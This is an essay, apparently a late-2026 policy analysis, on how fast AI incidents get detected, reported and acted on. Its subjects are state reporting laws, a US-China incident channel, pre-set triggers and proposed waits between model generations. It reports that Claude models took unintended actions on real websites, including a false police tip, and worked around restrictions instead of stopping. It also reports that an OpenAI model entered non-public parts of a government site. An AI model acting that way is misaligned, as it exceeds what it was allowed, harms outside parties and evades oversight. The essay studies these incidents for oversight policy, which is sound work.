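The new state laws set deadlines for companies, not governments. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York's 72-hour rule will apply to developers of frontier AI with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

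These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, or has good reason to think one has happened, so they do not limit how long detection takes. If a company takes 60 days to notice a problem, the government hears of it after at most 63 days under New York's rule and 75 under California's. New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but it shortens the total by only 16%. A company that monitors its models closely will also have more incidents to report, which gives companies a reason to monitor less unless the law requires it.

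How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. California's law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. It was in force throughout the two best-documented cases of 2026 but probably did not require a report on either.

### A false tip to the police

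In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic described this and similar events on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and everyday internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

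The decision and the repair were easy because a company can disconnect its own test systems in a day without asking anyone. Detection took two months, even though the tip was on someone else's website and nobody was trying to hide it. That is most of the time between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a developer this slow could have its next model nearly ready before it learned what the last one had done.

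Random checks can find a secret training run on thousands of chips, but they are little use for finding a single message. A company that reviews 1% of its models' sessions has a 1% chance of picking the right one. Software that reads every session can do better, and a company could run it in real time. The case is not evidence of how quickly Anthropic would notice something worse, since a harmless form on a police website triggers fewer alerts than a stolen model. But Anthropic had the advantage of searching its own records, while foreign inspectors would have to find a violation in records someone else kept.

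### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

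| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" of 2026 | The two companies find the weaknesses and promptly tell the US government |
| 2 December 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) calls for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography |
| 5 December 2026 | The companies confirm their discoveries |
| 1 January 2027 | New American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
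| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own cryptography, critical systems first |
| 2029 | Google's target, set earlier |
| 2030 | Deadline for the US federal government, moved forward from 2035 earlier in 2026 |

The companies seem to have done well at detection, which here means finding the flaw before an enemy does. The weaknesses were as old as the algorithms, and generations of human cryptographers had missed them. Assessment also went reasonably fast. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after an American briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

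Repair is the slow stage. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own migration to quantum-resistant encryption several years from now, but will try to do it in about seven months. Most organisations have fewer engineers and older equipment. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA told operators to list where they use public-key cryptography and deal with equipment that cannot be updated. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

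The companies are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the window is left. As an illustration, if the companies found the weaknesses at the start of October 2026 and a Chinese laboratory could repeat the work seven months later (the average gap between the two countries' released models), the laboratory would succeed at the start of May 2027. That would be up to two months before the American companies had finished and at least two and a half years before the federal deadline.

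The gap between unreleased models may be longer than seven months. But the announcement gave every laboratory a reason to look for such weaknesses by showing that they exist and that AI can find them. Two companies had already found some independently within months of each other, which makes a third discovery more likely.

For some secrets the window has already closed. DiMolfetta reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now, which they can store until they are able to read them. The mathematician Michele Mosca wrote down the condition for this danger with quantum computers in mind, and it applies equally well here. An attacker will be able to read something that still matters if

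**time the data must stay secret + time to replace the cryptography > time until an attacker can break it**

If an attacker needs three years to break the current encryption, a company that replaces its cryptography in seven months protects anything that has to stay secret for up to 29 months. A diplomatic cable that must stay secret for ten years is at risk even if the foreign ministry replaces all its cryptography tomorrow.

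The disclosure did not go smoothly. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA issued its warning, which eight technology companies endorsed, but the NSA and two other government offices also issued a separate statement denying any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how these messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the situation was.

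Both official messages could be true, since a threat that is years away is urgent if the repair takes years. But secrecy about the cause left room for confusion. Otto's article, published that Wednesday, linked the NSA's push to Anthropic's work on the post-quantum standards, and the companies didn't say the two were unrelated until Saturday. In the meantime, a careful engineer could have concluded that the new standards were the weak ones and put off moving to them, the opposite of what the NSA wanted.

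Publishing everything would have been worse, because attackers can use a method immediately, while defenders need years to protect against it. But the companies could still have said on the first day which standards were safe. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, said the companies had cooperated as they promised in the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments they signed in September. Voluntary cooperation worked this time between two American companies and their own government, but a Chinese laboratory that made the same discovery would presumably tell Beijing first.

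### A line between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Officials had held a first discussion of AI during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council expected it "in November 2026", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The two militaries are also to have a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

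It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as the two governments had promised, because neither appears to have confirmed by early December that they held a session of the dialogue separate from President Trump and President Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. At the meeting, Xi urged closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the summit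 to oppose global AI rules.

The channel may not be working yet either. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent still described it as something the countries were establishing. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments had still not explained which incidents would qualify, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

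The channel is not late by the standard of the Moscow–Washington hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and Khrushchev had his final answer read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the crisis, and the line opened ten weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI made their announcement on 5 December, ten weeks after the Washington summit.

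The hotline carried typed messages, which gave leaders time to think and translators time to translate accurately. It proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to warn each other at once if an accident might set off a nuclear weapon or if their warning systems picked up unidentified objects. A 1987 agreement led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are open day and night. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses these centers as a model for AI. They suit routine notices better than a presidential hotline because trained staff can send a standard message without waiting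 for a leader.

An AI channel would be most useful for accidents that look like attacks. EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if a model did the same to a Chinese government system during a tense week, officials in Beijing might well assume that American intelligence had sent it.

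Suppose they would put the chance of a deliberate attack at 10%, and that Washington would send a prompt explanation after 90% of accidents and a false one after half of deliberate attacks. An explanation would then lower the chance of an attack only to about 6%, because an attacker can send one too. Silence would raise it to about 36%, even though it may mean only that the company has not noticed the problem, as Anthropic had not for most of two months. Both governments therefore need to agree on what they will report and how long a report may take, or the channel could make some accidents look worse.

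A warning also has to reach someone willing to receive it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the new arrangements include no verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding) rather than arms control. This seems right. In the timing test, the channel can shorten detection and assessment after an accident that a government is willing to admit, but it does not help with a secret breakout, because the cheater will not report it.

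### Deciding in advance

A government can save time by choosing its response before it needs one. In the earlier example of a secret AI programme, a response chosen in advance would take effect at month 8 instead of month 10. That is still slightly too late for an 8-month breakout, so the government would also have to do some of the preparation in advance, for instance by passing the necessary law or signing contracts with the people who would carry out the response.

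Anthropic already has a trigger of this kind. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its estimate that progress had doubled, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR thought the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

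Expectations give earlier warning than measurements, but they rely more on the judgement of the company that has to bear the consequences. Measurements can also be imprecise, as the wide range of METR's estimate shows. Suppose a rule applies when the measured speed-up exceeds 2, and measurements have a standard deviation of 0.45. A company whose true speed-up is 1.6 has a 19% chance of triggering the rule by mistake, and one whose true speed-up is 2.4 has the same chance of not triggering it when it should. Requiring two independent measurements above 2 cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 3.5% but raises the chance of a miss to 34%. If each measurement takes 11 weeks, as METR's did, the second also delays the response by 11 weeks unless two teams work at the same time.

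Triggers can also change the behaviour they are supposed to control. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, partly because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. Regulators then suspended the rule. An AI company that expects to reach a limit next month has a similar reason to start its largest training run before then.

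In September 1962 Kennedy warned publicly that the gravest issues would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. He did not expect it to do so, but the warning committed him to respond if it did. On the first day of the crisis he told his advisers that he should have said the United States did not care. Since he had given the warning, he thought that doing nothing would encourage the Soviet Union to go further.

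Standing authority lets an official act without waiting for a new law or agreement, but it doesn't require the official to act. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the model the next day and the American regulator followed on 13 March, both without having to ask their legislatures. But the American regulator had the same power after the first crash, in October 2018. That December, its analysts estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left unfixed, yet the regulator let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. A regulator with authority and evidence can still wait, especially if it relies on the company for advice.

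False alarms and premature commitment matter less when the automatic step is small and easy to reverse. If a temporary stop would do a tenth as much harm as the event it would prevent, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of that event exceeds 10%. Leaders in the earlier example had to be about 57% sure before a preventive war made sense. A sensible trigger might therefore only bring in evaluators or delay one training run, while people who have seen the evidence decide on anything that could start a war. The power should lapse after a set time unless someone renews it, as emergency changes would after 30 days under the 2025 draft treaty.

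### Outside evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days

Decisions go faster when someone trustworthy already has access to the facts. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, three months after they signed. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

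Three months is fast for any government programme, so fast that companies must choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Even METR, which has a reputation for independence, had to let Anthropic redact most of its best evidence.

Some people in the industry want the government to go further. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law that would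 require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading companies, put evaluators inside their laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait targets the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on how quickly evaluators can work. METR's team needed 11 weeks, or 77 days, to study Anthropic's acceleration. A 60-day wait would have ended before the team finished, and a 90-day wait would have left the government 13 days to read the findings and act. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could start sooner, which is a good reason to adopt the two proposals together.

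A mandatory wait would also give a rival government that was watching an open programme more time to respond. In the example of the 8-month breakout, the response came two months late. If the leading company had to wait 60 days along the way, the response would arrive just as the programme succeeded, and with a 90-day wait it would arrive a month early. The rule would not help against a secret programme, because the people running it would ignore it.

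A rival may keep going while a company waits. Suppose an American company needs six months for each generation of models, and a Chinese company works at the same speed but seven months behind. If only the American company has to wait, its lead shrinks with every generation.

| Generation | American company, 3-month wait | American company, 2-month wait | Chinese company, no wait |
|---|---|---|---|
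| First | month 9 | month 8 | month 13 |
| Second | month 18 | month 16 | month 19 |
| Third | month 27 | month 24 | month 25 |
| Fourth | month 36 | month 32 | month 31 |

The Chinese company takes the lead in the third generation if the wait is longer and in the fourth if it is shorter. This is close to a worst case. If Chinese companies get most of their progress from copying, as in Gan's example, they would slow down too, and the American company's lead would last considerably longer. The American company might also use the wait for work that does not need the new model.

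David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually by putting competitors at a disadvantage. The charge has some merit for mandatory assessments and testing. These would cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they would cost Anthropic, although a revenue threshold like New York's would exempt most small companies. The leading companies' experts would also probably help write the tests. The charge is less convincing for the wait, which would fall mainly on whichever company had the strongest model, and Anthropic would be among the first to lose time.

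The companies can't easily slow down together without a law. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

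A U.S. law could impose the wait on American companies but not on Chinese ones. The two governments could discuss a matching wait in the new dialogue, but inspectors would find it hard to check compliance, because using a model to write research code looks much like using it to write any other code.
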